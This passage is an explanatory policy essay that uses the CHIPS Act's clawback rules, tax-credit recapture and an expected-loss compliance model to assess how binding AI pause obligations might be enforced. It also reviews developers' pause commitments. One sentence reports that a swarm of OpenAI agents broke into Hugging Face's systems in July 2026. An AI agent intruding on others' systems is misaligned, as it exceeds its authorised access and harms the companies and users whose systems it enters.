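# Subsidy clawbacks as a model for AI pause obligations: the CHIPS Act and other industrial subsidies

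## What a subsidy clawback is, and what a pause obligation would require of one

A subsidy clawback is a condition that lets a funder take back money it has already paid if the recipient breaks a stated promise. Governments attach such conditions to the money they give companies for factories, jobs or research. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the US government can recover a chipmaker's whole award if the company expands certain manufacturing in China. Clawbacks might also be useful in artificial intelligence. A developer that accepts public money, or computing power that the public pays for, could agree to forfeit it if it fails to stop training or releasing a model when it had promised to. Whether that would work depends partly on the mechanics of subsidies and partly on what AI developers have promised, which is less now than in 2023.

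### How governments pay subsidies and take them back

The simplest subsidy is a grant, which the recipient keeps as long as it meets the terms of the award. A government can also lend money on easier terms than a bank would offer, or guarantee a bank's loan and pay only if the borrower defaults. A company claims a tax credit by making a qualifying investment, calculating the credit and subtracting it from its tax bill, often without advance approval of the project.

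Funders usually pay large grants in installments, each released when the company completes an agreed step, called a milestone. By July 2025, the US Department of Commerce had made chip awards containing 161 milestones, dated from November 2024 to October 2033, and companies had submitted completion reports for 24 of them, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

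When a recipient breaks a promise, the funder can refuse to pay the rest of the award, which is called withholding. It can also demand back what it has already paid, which is a clawback in the strict sense. The tax-law form of a clawback is recapture, in which the tax authority raises the company's tax bill to recover a credit the company has already claimed. For a loan, the nearest equivalent is to declare a default and demand early repayment of the balance. A third option is to let the company keep the money but bar it from future awards.

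Suppose a funder promises $100 million in five equal payments and the company breaks a condition after the second. The funder can withhold the remaining $60 million, but it needs a clawback to recover the $40 million already paid. If the breach comes after the fifth payment, nothing is left to withhold, and the funder must rely on the clawback for the full $100 million.

Withholding money is much easier than clawing it back. When a funder withholds, the company has to show that it has done what it promised, and a funder with doubts can wait. To claw money back, the funder has to show that the company broke its promise and then collect from a company that has probably spent the money on buildings and machinery. But withholding only works for promises that fall due before the last payment. The CHIPS restriction on expansion in China lasts ten years from the date of the award. Commerce made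 its first award in September 2024, so the earliest of these restrictions ends in September 2034, almost a year after the last milestone on the July 2025 schedule. If payments follow the milestones, every company on that schedule will have received all its money before its restriction ends.

Barring a company from future awards costs the funder little. It is also worth little against a company that does not want another one.

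### The CHIPS Act in outline

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, during a global chip shortage that lasted from 2020 into 2023. The deeper worry was that the US share of the world's chip-making capacity had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent by 2022, and that Taiwan and South Korea made most of the advanced logic and memory chips. Congress appropriated $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, which the Commerce Department can give as grants, loans or loan guarantees. The CHIPS Program Office, part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the program. GAO found that, as of July 2025, Commerce had awarded $30.9 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies for 40 projects. The awards covered a median of 14.2 percent of what the companies expected to spend on building and equipment.

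The same Act created a separate tax credit for investment in chip plants, initially worth 25 percent of the qualifying cost. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service administer it. One company can therefore hold a negotiated award from one department and a tax credit from another, with different officials responsible for recovering each.

Commerce calls the Act's national-security conditions "guardrails". U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America*, a 2023 press release, sets out the two that matter most here: a ten-year limit on expanding chip manufacturing in "countries of concern", China among them, and a limit on joint research and technology licensing with listed foreign parties. A company that breaks either can lose the entire award. (GAO uses the word more loosely, to include the target dates by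 which a company must start and finish its project.)

### The four parts of a pause obligation

A pause obligation is a binding duty on an AI developer to stop specified training or deployment when a stated trigger occurs. To write one, the parties have to settle the act the developer must stop, the trigger, who judges whether it has occurred, and what happens if the developer refuses.

A pause obligation can cover a single narrow act, such as pretraining (the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data), release to customers, or the use of a new model inside the company to help build the next one. It therefore differs from a general halt to AI development, and objections to a general halt may not apply to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls stopping or pausing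 AI development "infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he announces that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model. The two positions are compatible if the pause is specific and temporary.

The trigger is harder to define. It could be a date, an incident, or a finding that a model has reached some dangerous capability. People usually have the last of these in mind, and Anthropic has spent more than two years trying to apply it. In a post explaining its February 2026 policy change, Anthropic (2026) reported that thresholds fixed in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not good evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still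 ambiguous, in part because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company applying its own policy can take precautions despite the ambiguity, as Anthropic says it did. A funder that wants $500 million back has a worse problem, because it may have to show a sceptical tribunal that the threshold was crossed.

Who judges matters for the same reason. The developer knows the most about its models and has the most to lose from a finding against itself. An agency or outside evaluator has less at stake but may not see enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay to which the November one is a sequel, offers a partial answer. In it, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators' job is to check that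 the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. This arrangement would give a judge good evidence, but it does not give the evaluators the authority to judge.

A clawback could create a consequence for refusing to pause, which is what the promises AI developers have made so far most plainly lack.

### What AI developers have promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy set out ascending "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also read the old policy as containing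 a commitment to pause. In the terms above, the policy had an act, a trigger and a judge, and Anthropic was the judge.

Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a much smaller one in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, have the final say on whether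 a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting development plans, though in some cases the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The company describes the policy as voluntary, and its board can amend it. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, and its contents page still lists the appendix.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious concern for any pause condition. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. A clawback does not solve the problem of rivals carrying on, because it makes breaking a promise more expensive only for the company that took the money. A programme that funded several rivals on the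 same terms might do better, since each would have some assurance that the others would stop too.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the break-in, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume when it was confident of having additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. These pauses were real and probably expensive, but OpenAI decided when to stop and kept control over when to start again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the slowdowns up to then were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad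 hoc decisions".

The federal government has not supplied the missing parts. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Some jurisdictions have gone further by statute. Anthropic points to laws in California, New York and the European Union that require large developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. That requirement still falls some way short of a duty to stop training at a stated point.

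Several more commitments followed in the autumn, and none of them binds a developer to pause. The most concrete is Anthropic's training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's November essay that puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic waited because it judged that it did not yet meet a higher standard it had set itself, not because of an incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a second step, an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier" before the company uses it in research on making later models more capable. This step is the more interesting as drafting,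 because the end of a training run is a much easier trigger to check than a dangerous capability, and the wait has a fixed length. Someone would still have to decide which models advance the frontier, and at present Anthropic does.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to an industry-wide trigger. Developers would agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a set standard. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he named neither an initial limit nor a starting date. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six governments have signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits the companies to shut systems down when things go wrong. This declaration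 is the closest to a pause obligation in form, but its trigger is very loose, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is not clear how anyone would enforce it. Google and Meta have not signed.

Amodei's outline for a federal law includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) contrasts this outline with a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban "superintelligent" AI outright. As of 30 November 2026, both were proposals.

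### Failing to build, and doing what one promised not to do

Most subsidy clawbacks punish a company for failing to deliver a plant or a number of jobs by a promised date. The CHIPS Act's target dates for starting and finishing projects are conditions of this kind. But under the Act's guardrails, a company can finish its Arizona factory on time, employ everyone it promised to, and still lose the award because of what it does in China. A pause obligation is like the guardrails because a developer breaks it by training or releasing a model it had agreed to hold back.

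This changes who has to find out whether the company kept its promise. A company that has built a factory wants the funder to know, because its next payment depends on it, and an inspector can visit to confirm it. Commerce certified one Arizona chip plant as complete in June 2025, which settled the question. A company that does something it promised not to do has good reason to keep quiet. Nobody can certify in 2025 that a company will not expand in China in 2031, so the funder has to keep checking for as long as the restriction lasts, often at sites and activities it did not fund.

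## What the CHIPS Act conditions say

The CHIPS guardrails require the government to monitor companies for ten years, including at plants it did not fund, and most of the legal text behind them defines what it must look for. Congress set the conditions in section 4652 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Semiconductor incentives*. The Department of Commerce added the definitions and the procedure in a regulation, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). Each company then signs an agreement with the Secretary of Commerce on or before the day of its award, and several of the numbers that determine whether it has complied appear only in that agreement.

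### Who makes the promise

The company or consortium that signs is the "covered entity". Under the Expansion Clawback, it may not engage in any "significant transaction" involving the "material expansion" of chip manufacturing capacity in a country of concern for ten years from the date of the award. The countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and State and the Director of National Intelligence. Congress named only China in the prohibition itself.

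The covered entity is responsible for its whole "affiliated group". Congress borrowed this term from tax law, where it generally means companies linked by at least 80 percent of the stock or voting power, and normally excludes foreign corporations. Congress did not apply that exclusion in the CHIPS Act, since a company could otherwise have expanded through a Chinese subsidiary without breaking its promise.

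The 80 percent threshold is high enough to leave out many joint ventures. Commerce first proposed to count any affiliate in which the recipient held 50 percent, but dropped this when commenters pointed to the figure in the statute. A recipient that owns 60 percent of a Chinese chipmaker is therefore not automatically responsible for what that chipmaker builds. The recipient's transactions with the venture still count, and Commerce can also argue, under general principles such as the law of agency, that the venture's acts were the recipient's own. Neither is likely to apply if the venture decided on and paid for its own expansion.

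"Manufacturing" covers making wafers (the thin discs that chips are built on), fabricating the chips, and packaging them. It does not cover refining polysilicon or building the machines that chip plants use, so a toolmaker with a CHIPS award can expand its Chinese factory. Commerce proposed a threshold of $100,000, totaled over the whole term, for a "significant" transaction. Companies objected that this was tiny compared with the cost of a chip plant. Commerce removed the figure and left each agreement to set its own.

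### Measuring an expansion

Commerce measures a fabrication plant's capacity in wafer starts per year, the number of blank wafers the plant can put into production. It uses wafers per year for plants that make the wafers themselves and packages per year for packaging plants. For plants that bond finished wafers on top of one another, it uses stacked wafers per year, because counting every wafer they start would overstate their output.

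The agreement records the capacity of each plant the company already has in a country of concern, based on Commerce's assessment of past measurements. Every later calculation starts from this baseline, so a company has good reason to argue for a high one. Commenters pointed out that plants seldom run at their planned capacity, and that output on the day of signing might be unusually low. Commerce partly accommodated them by allowing the Secretary to record the planned capacity, or some lower figure, if a company is still equipping, expanding or modernizing a plant when it signs.

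An existing plant may grow by up to 5 percent over the ten years. Suppose a company makes advanced memory chips at a plant in China, and its agreement records 1,200,000 wafer starts per year. Five percent of that is 60,000. In the second year the company builds a new cleanroom (the filtered, dust-free space in which chips are made) and gains 40,000 wafer starts, or 3.3 percent, which is within the limit. In the sixth year it adds a production line that brings another 30,000. That line alone would be a 2.5 percent increase, but additions accumulate, so the total is now 70,000, or 5.8 percent, and the company has materially expanded the plant.

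The result might be different if the company had added the same 30,000 by installing faster machines in its old cleanroom. Under the rule, an increase counts only if it is due to a new cleanroom, production line or other physical space. Commerce chose this test after chipmakers explained that they must constantly upgrade equipment to stay competitive. It agreed that cleanroom space, unlike monthly output, does not ordinarily fluctuate, and added that space is "substantially easier to monitor". Any pause condition for AI would need a quantity that is as easy to measure. The allowance for upgrades is not perfectly clear, however. In its analysis of the rule's costs, Commerce wrote that companies could upgrade existing plants if overall production capacity does not increase, which is narrower than the definition, so a cautious company would ask Commerce before making an upgrade that adds capacity.

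A company that exceeds its limit is liable for everything the government has given it, whether it does so by a few hundred wafers a year or by building three new plants. Only the Secretary can reduce this, by negotiating a lesser remedy.

### Old chips and new plants

Congress made two exceptions for "legacy" chips, which are older types that remain in wide use. For logic chips, which process data, legacy means the 28-nanometer generation or older (a smaller number generally denotes a newer generation). Commerce counts computers' working memory as legacy if it is above 18 nanometers, on a standard measure of spacing, and flash storage if it has fewer than 128 layers. It excluded from the legacy category any chips it considers critical to national security, whatever their age, including those hardened against radiation and those designed for quantum computers. The Secretary must consider at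 least every two years whether to add to the legacy list, so a plant that is prohibited in 2026 may be allowed by 2030.

Existing legacy plants are exempt from the 5 percent limit, but Commerce set a separate limit for them. If a company adds space or production lines that raise capacity by 10 percent or more over the term, the plant no longer counts as an existing plant and loses the exemption. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in October 2025, describe such plants as free to grow "by ten percent". Under the wording of the rule, which prevails wherever the two conflict, an increase of exactly 10 percent is already too much. If the plant in the example made legacy chips, it could add any number of wafer starts below 120,000, including the extra 70,000, and keep the exemption.

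The 10 percent limit is not in the statute, and industry opposed it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, argued in its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) that Congress had expressly exempted existing legacy plants. Commerce replied that, without a limit, a company could evade the ban on new capacity by enlarging an old plant. The association has the plainer reading of the exemption, but Commerce has a point, because it is hard to call a plant "existing" when it has doubled in size.

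New plants caused a more embarrassing problem. The September 2023 rule defined material expansion as an increase in the capacity "of an existing facility". Read literally, this would have stopped a company from enlarging a Chinese plant by 6 percent but allowed it to build a new one. Commerce corrected the definition in late December, about a month after the rule took effect, in a short amendment with the same title, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), subtitled "Revised Definition of 'Material Expansion'". Any construction of a new chip plant in a country of concern now counts as a material expansion. Commerce argued that it had always intended this, since its explanation of the draft had mentioned new plants and commenters had assumed that the ban would cover them. The argument is convincing, but the gap created by the word "existing" remained after public comment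 and revision, and Commerce needed a second rule to close it.

The other exception allows a new plant, or a large expansion of an old one, if it makes legacy chips and "predominately serves the market" of a country of concern. Commerce defines this to mean that at least 85 percent of the plant's output, by value, goes into final products used in that country. A chip that a Chinese plant sells to a Chinese phone maker doesn't count toward the 85 percent if the phone ends up in Germany. Chipmakers objected that they sell through long chains of distributors and often cannot know where their chips go. Commerce acknowledged that companies might have to build new tracking systems and expected them to do so. This may be the hardest part of the Expansion Clawback to verify, because the evidence is in other companies' sales records.

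### Sharing technology

The Technology Clawback bars a covered entity from knowingly engaging in joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" if the work relates to a technology that raises national-security concerns. The restriction lasts for the term of the award, which may be shorter or longer than ten years. Commerce had wanted ten years for both clawbacks because a single period would be easier to monitor, but it dropped that plan when commenters pointed out that Congress had written two different periods.

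Forbidden partners include companies under US sanctions or on the export-control Entity List, and any company organized under Chinese law or with its main place of business in China. A company elsewhere is also forbidden if such parties together hold at least 25 percent of its votes, board seats or equity. For individuals, location matters as well as nationality. In examples Commerce gave, an Iranian working in Russia is covered, but a Chinese citizen lawfully working in South Korea is not.

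The forbidden subjects are the chips Commerce lists as critical to national security, the electronics that export rules already control on national-security or regional-stability grounds, and anything the Secretary adds. Having an export license does not excuse a violation, and NIST warns in its answers to companies that the CHIPS restrictions may be tighter than those attached to a license. Commerce reasoned that a company that takes public money to strengthen the American supply chain accepts more obligations than the law places on everyone else.

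A company acts "knowingly" if it knows a fact or is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. Commerce can infer that awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out. So a company that never asks who owns its research partner cannot rely on its ignorance, but one that makes a proper inquiry and is deceived has probably not broken the condition. The Expansion Clawback does not include the word "knowingly", presumably because a company would know it was building a cleanroom.

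Companies also have a safe harbor for work already under way. The prohibition applies only to technologies that the Secretary identified before the research or licensing began, and Commerce treated the publication of its rule on 25 September 2023 as that identification. Earlier projects may continue if the company lists them in its agreement. Commerce requires the list in response to a commenter who feared that companies would rush to make late deals and claim they had started earlier. The Secretary can still require a company to end an earlier project before it receives any money, or refuse it an award.

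### No discretion over the recipient, more over its relatives

The CHIPS Act is stricter about technology than about factories. If a covered entity breaks the Technology Clawback, the Secretary of Commerce "shall recover the full amount" of the award. The statute allows the Secretary to accept a negotiated mitigation agreement instead of full repayment for a planned expansion in China, but it has no such provision for technology violations. One commenter asked Commerce to create a mitigation process for them, and Commerce replied that it had no choice under the Act.

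The same sentence of the statute binds the covered entity but does not mention affiliates, so a corporation could have one subsidiary collect the award while the parent, or another subsidiary, licensed the technology to a Chinese partner. Commerce first tried to cover affiliates directly. Commenters objected that Congress had mentioned the affiliated group only in the Expansion Clawback, and Commerce accepted that the Technology Clawback itself applies only to the company that signs the agreement.

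Commerce then used a different power. Congress lets the Secretary make CHIPS agreements on terms the Secretary considers appropriate, so Commerce added a further promise to each agreement. If a "related entity" does something that would violate the Technology Clawback had the recipient done it, the Secretary can recover up to the full amount, or accept a mitigation agreement or a milder remedy. A related entity is any company that controls the recipient, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, a much broader group than the 80 percent group. Commerce was free to make these remedies graduated because they come from the agreement, not the mandatory clause.

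A subsidiary may lose a tenth of its award if its parent company hands sensitive know-how to a Chinese partner, but it would lose the whole award for doing the same itself. Commerce defended the softer terms for parents as a way to prevent evasion while giving companies some of the flexibility they had asked for. The arrangement also shows that officials can keep discretion over enforcement even when a legislature fixes the penalty. The Secretary must recover the full award after a final finding against a covered entity, but "may" open a review and "may" make a determination. An official who thought full repayment excessive could therefore choose not to open a review.

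### From notification to repayment

The Expansion Clawback relies first on the company to report itself. The company must notify Commerce of any planned significant transaction that may involve a material expansion in a country of concern, even if it is sure an exception applies. The chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notification, which must identify the parties and their owners, any significant foreign financing, the types of chip, and the plant's current and planned capacity. A company that relies on the local-market exception must also document where people will use the final products. Commerce assumed it would receive at most ten notifications a year and estimated the staff cost of reviewing them at about $110,000 annually.

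The Secretary can also open a review without a notification, based on any available information, including tips from outsiders. Commerce thought an expansion was unlikely to escape notice, because a chip plant needs costly equipment, takes years to start up and attracts the trade press. That argument is reasonable for plants but poor for research, and Commerce created no duty to notify for research or licensing.

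Once a review of an expansion begins, it runs as follows.

1. The Secretary makes an initial determination within 90 days. Congress counted these days from receipt of the notification, but under the rule they run from the day the Secretary accepts it as complete. The clock stops whenever Commerce is waiting for further information, and during a government shutdown.
2. The company has 14 days to ask for reconsideration. If it does not, the initial determination becomes final.
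3. If the company does ask, the Secretary issues a final determination within 60 days of receiving the request.
4. After an adverse final determination, the company must cease or abandon the transaction. It has 45 days to send a signed letter certifying that it has done so, and a false statement in the letter is a crime.

If nothing interrupts the process, it takes at most 209 days from an accepted notification to the company's letter. The Secretary can suspend further payments during this time, since that requires only an initial finding of a violation.

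If a company notifies Commerce of a planned transaction and drops the plan when Commerce refuses, it keeps its award. If it has already carried out a prohibited transaction, it owes the full amount under the rule, even if it then stops, unless the Secretary waives recovery. This gives companies a strong reason to report early, at least if they expect Commerce to find out eventually.

A waiver requires a mitigation agreement. After consulting the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary can negotiate measures that reduce the security risk and waive some or all of the repayment in return. Congress allowed this for planned transactions, and Commerce extended it to transactions already undertaken. If the company later breaks the agreement, the Secretary may recover the whole award. NIST has ruled out exemptions and special licenses, but the Secretary and the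 company can still extend the deadlines or amend the underlying agreement by mutual consent.

The Technology Clawback has a shorter and harsher procedure. The company has three business days to supply any information Commerce requests, unless it obtains an extension. Commerce has no deadline for its initial determination. The company again has 14 days to seek reconsideration, and Commerce makes its final determination within 45 days of the initial one. Unlike a company that abandons a planned expansion, a company that ends the project cannot save its award by doing so.

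A final determination under either clawback turns the award into a debt to the United States. The company's agreement sets the time for payment, and the government can refer an unpaid debt to the Department of Justice. Interest runs only from the Secretary's final notification, and the rule does not set a rate. If a company receives $1 billion in 2025, breaks its promise in 2030, and gets the final notification in 2031, it owes $1 billion plus interest from 2031. It pays no interest for the six years before the notification.

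A company that disputes a decision under the Expansion Clawback has limited recourse, because Congress exempted the Secretary's functions under that clawback from the part of administrative law that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court. The company might still try to sue over the agreement itself. The exemption appears only in the paragraph on expansion, so companies may still be able to bring an ordinary challenge under the Technology Clawback, where the penalty is mandatory.

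The public may learn little about how these conditions are applied. Commerce must keep the records that companies submit confidential, except for legal proceedings and information that a company agrees to release. The Secretary must tell the relevant committees of Congress about a violation of the expansion agreement within 60 days of finding it, and explain what Commerce is doing about it. But outsiders cannot see when a company proposes an expansion, is told no and drops it.

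### What industry asked for and what it got

The Department of Commerce received 27 submissions on its draft, from trade associations, multinational chipmakers, individuals, a law firm, a union and a foreign government, among others. Most wanted looser terms, but a few did not. One commenter warned that China could easily set up small research bodies that no one could track. Beyond the changes already described, these were the main requests and answers in the department's rule.

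| Request | Commerce's answer |
|---|---|
| Measure capacity by the year instead of the month | Agreed |
| Raise the 5 percent limit for existing plants | Refused |
| Raise the legacy limit from 10 percent to 15 or 25 percent | Refused |
| Lower the local-market share from 85 percent to 50 or 70 percent | Refused |
| Protect companies that believe in good faith that they meet the local-market share | Refused |
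| Treat older ways of stacking chips as legacy packaging | Agreed |
| Treat improved versions of 28-nanometer technology as legacy | Refused |
| Leave patents out of technology licensing | Agreed, because patents are already public |
| Leave out work in international standards bodies | Agreed |
| Leave out research within one corporate family | Agreed |
| Leave out joint testing between toolmakers and materials suppliers | Refused |
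| Leave out basic research and published information | Refused for joint research |
| Give Commerce ten days to check that a notification is complete | Refused |

Commerce's concessions were mostly about which activities to restrict. It accepted that a chipmaker has to service its products, sit on standards committees and talk to its own Chinese subsidiary, and it wrote exceptions for each. The exception for corporate families was nearly unavoidable. A recipient's Chinese subsidiary is itself a foreign entity of concern, so without the exception the company could not have done research with its own staff there. Commerce left the percentage limits unchanged, reasoning that Congress had asked for a ban on material expansion and that a larger allowance would defeat the purpose.

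Commerce refused to exempt basic research because, it argued, a joint project may start from public knowledge but can produce advances that are not public, and the foreign partner would share in them. The same reasoning explains why Commerce was relaxed about patents but strict about trade secrets.

### Deadlines and the tax credit

Besides the guardrails, the Act has two other conditions. The first is a clawback for projects that miss their target dates. Congress told the Secretary to "progressively recover up to the full amount" of the award, but did not say how fast recovery should progress. The Secretary can waive repayment for delays that a company could not foresee or control, and must inform Congress within 15 days of doing so.

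The award agreements turned this into three dates, which GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) explains. The anticipated completion date is when the parties expect the company to reach a milestone, and a company that misses it loses nothing. The due date, or "longstop" date, is the last day the company can complete the milestone and still receive the payment attached to it. The clawback date applies to the whole project, and if the company has not finished by then, Commerce may demand back money it has already paid.

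All three dates are negotiable. According to GAO, one recipient agreed with Commerce to move them for two projects, which it now expects to complete two years later than first planned. In exchange, it added a project elsewhere that it could bring online sooner. Another recipient changed only its anticipated dates and kept its clawback date. (Intel's award, which Commerce rewrote in August 2025, no longer follows this pattern.) A clawback date may therefore matter less as a punishment for delay than as a way to make recipients negotiate over it while the government has leverage.

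The other device is recapture of the investment tax credit in section 48D of the tax code. Congress has since raised the credit to 35 percent for property that companies bring into service after 2025. Under *Title 26, §48D*, property does not qualify if construction begins after 31 December 2026, but recapture will remain possible for many years after that date. If a company that has claimed the credit makes a significant transaction that materially expands its chip capacity in a country of concern within ten years of bringing the property into service, its tax bill for that year rises by the entire credit on that property. The company can avoid this if it satisfies the Treasury that it ceased or abandoned the transaction within 45 days of receiving notice of an adverse determination. This is more forgiving than Commerce's rule because a company that has already acted can still avoid recapture.

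For many companies, recapture of the tax credit could cost more than clawback of the CHIPS award. If the whole cost of a $10 billion plant qualifies for the 35 percent credit, the credit is worth $3.5 billion. A CHIPS award at the median share GAO found, 14.2 percent, would be $1.42 billion.

The two restrictions also start and end at different times. If a company received its award in December 2024 and brings the plant into service in June 2028, the Expansion Clawback ends in December 2034 and the recapture period in June 2038. One commenter asked for a single ten-year period, but Commerce declined because Congress had set the term. The exceptions differ too. The tax statute exempts a transaction that primarily expands capacity for legacy chips, and does not itself require the chips to serve the local market.

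Commerce and the Treasury harmonized their definitions as far as they thought the two laws allowed. Another commenter suggested a joint tribunal to judge possible violations for both departments, which Commerce promised to consider. Under the current rules, a company that expands in China may have to defend the same cleanroom to both departments, and could in principle lose its Commerce award but keep its tax credit.

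## When the threat of repayment should change what a firm does

Commerce can demand back a chipmaker's entire award if the company expands a Chinese plant slightly beyond the limit. A company deciding whether to expand will discount that threat, since Commerce might not find out, might not act, or might fail to collect. Economists usually model this decision by comparing what the company gains from breaking its promise with what it expects to lose, with each possible loss weighted by its probability.

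### The compliance inequality

A company partway through a subsidy can lose the money it is still waiting for and the money it already has. If it cares only about profit, it complies when

**p × (w × U + c × A) ≥ B**

Here B is the gain from breaking the promise, and p is the chance that the funder detects the breach. U is the unpaid part of the award, and w is the chance that the funder withholds it. A is the sum already paid, and c is the chance that the funder recovers it.

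In an invented example, a company has received $2 billion of a $5 billion award. If the agency detects a breach, it withholds the remaining $3 billion with probability 0.9, which costs the company $2.7 billion on average. It recovers the $2 billion already paid with probability 0.3, which costs another $0.6 billion on average. A detected breach therefore costs the company $3.3 billion on average, and with a 0.9 chance of detection, the expected loss is $2.97 billion. The company should comply unless the breach is worth more than that. Once the agency has paid the whole $5 billion, the company could have more to repay, but the agency has nothing left to withhold, so the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.3 × $5 billion, or $1.35 billion.

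To recover money, an agency has to demand repayment, win any dispute, and collect. Even if each step is more likely than not to succeed, with chances of 60, 70 and 70 percent, c is only about 0.3.

Detection affects both kinds of loss. If p were 0.3 instead of 0.9, as it might be for a research partnership, the expected loss with $2 billion paid would be only $0.99 billion.

The inequality also assumes that a company that complies keeps its money. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the agency takes the money back from a company that has complied, by mistake or for an unrelated political reason. Complying then lowers the chance of losing the money by 0.8 instead of 0.9, and the incentive to comply falls from $2.97 billion to $2.64 billion. The history of federal funding gives some basis for this fear. *Ending the "Woke" Wars* (Hills, 2026) gives examples from Nixon to Trump of presidents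 using vaguely defined powers over federal money to impose contested civil-rights mandates.

### How the threat weakens over ten years

In the example, the agency would withhold money it has not yet paid nine times in ten, but recover money it has already paid three times in ten. Allowing for the chance of detection, each billion dollars it pays out therefore lowers the expected loss by $540 million. After the last payment, the expected loss stays at $1.35 billion for the rest of the term.

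The gain from a breach shrinks too, because the company can lawfully expand when the restriction ends. With one year left, a breach gains it only a year's head start. Suppose each year of head start is worth $350 million, and the agency pays the award in five equal annual installments.

| Years since award | Paid so far | Expected loss from breach | Gain from breach | Does breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
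| 0 | $0 | $4.05 billion | $3.50 billion | No |
| 1 | $1 billion | $3.51 billion | $3.15 billion | No |
| 2 | $2 billion | $2.97 billion | $2.80 billion | No |
| 3 | $3 billion | $2.43 billion | $2.45 billion | Just |
| 4 | $4 billion | $1.89 billion | $2.10 billion | Yes |
| 5 | $5 billion | $1.35 billion | $1.75 billion | Yes |
| 6 | $5 billion | $1.35 billion | $1.40 billion | Just |
| 7 | $5 billion | $1.35 billion | $1.05 billion | No |

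On these numbers, the dangerous period runs from the third payment until shortly after the sixth anniversary. Inflation, which the table leaves out, would lengthen that period because under the CHIPS rule a company pays no interest for the years before the final notification. At 3 percent inflation, $5 billion repaid in the tenth year is worth about $3.7 billion in first-year dollars.

The table also assumes that a company keeps its head start if the agency catches it. This is too generous to the company in the case of a factory, because Commerce can order the company to abandon the expansion, and the company may have to write off a new cleanroom. The assumption is about right for technology, since a Chinese partner that has learned a process still knows it after the license ends.

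A funder can shorten the period when breach is profitable by withholding some of the money. If the agency held the last $1 billion until the tenth year, the expected loss would never fall below $1.89 billion, and breach would stop being profitable in the middle of the fifth year. The American Prospect reported that some cities and states go further and pay nothing until the company has hit its targets. That suits a promise to create jobs, which a company can fulfill in a year or two, but a company that promised not to do something for ten years would have to wait all ten for money it needs to build the plant.

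### The ceiling on a clawback

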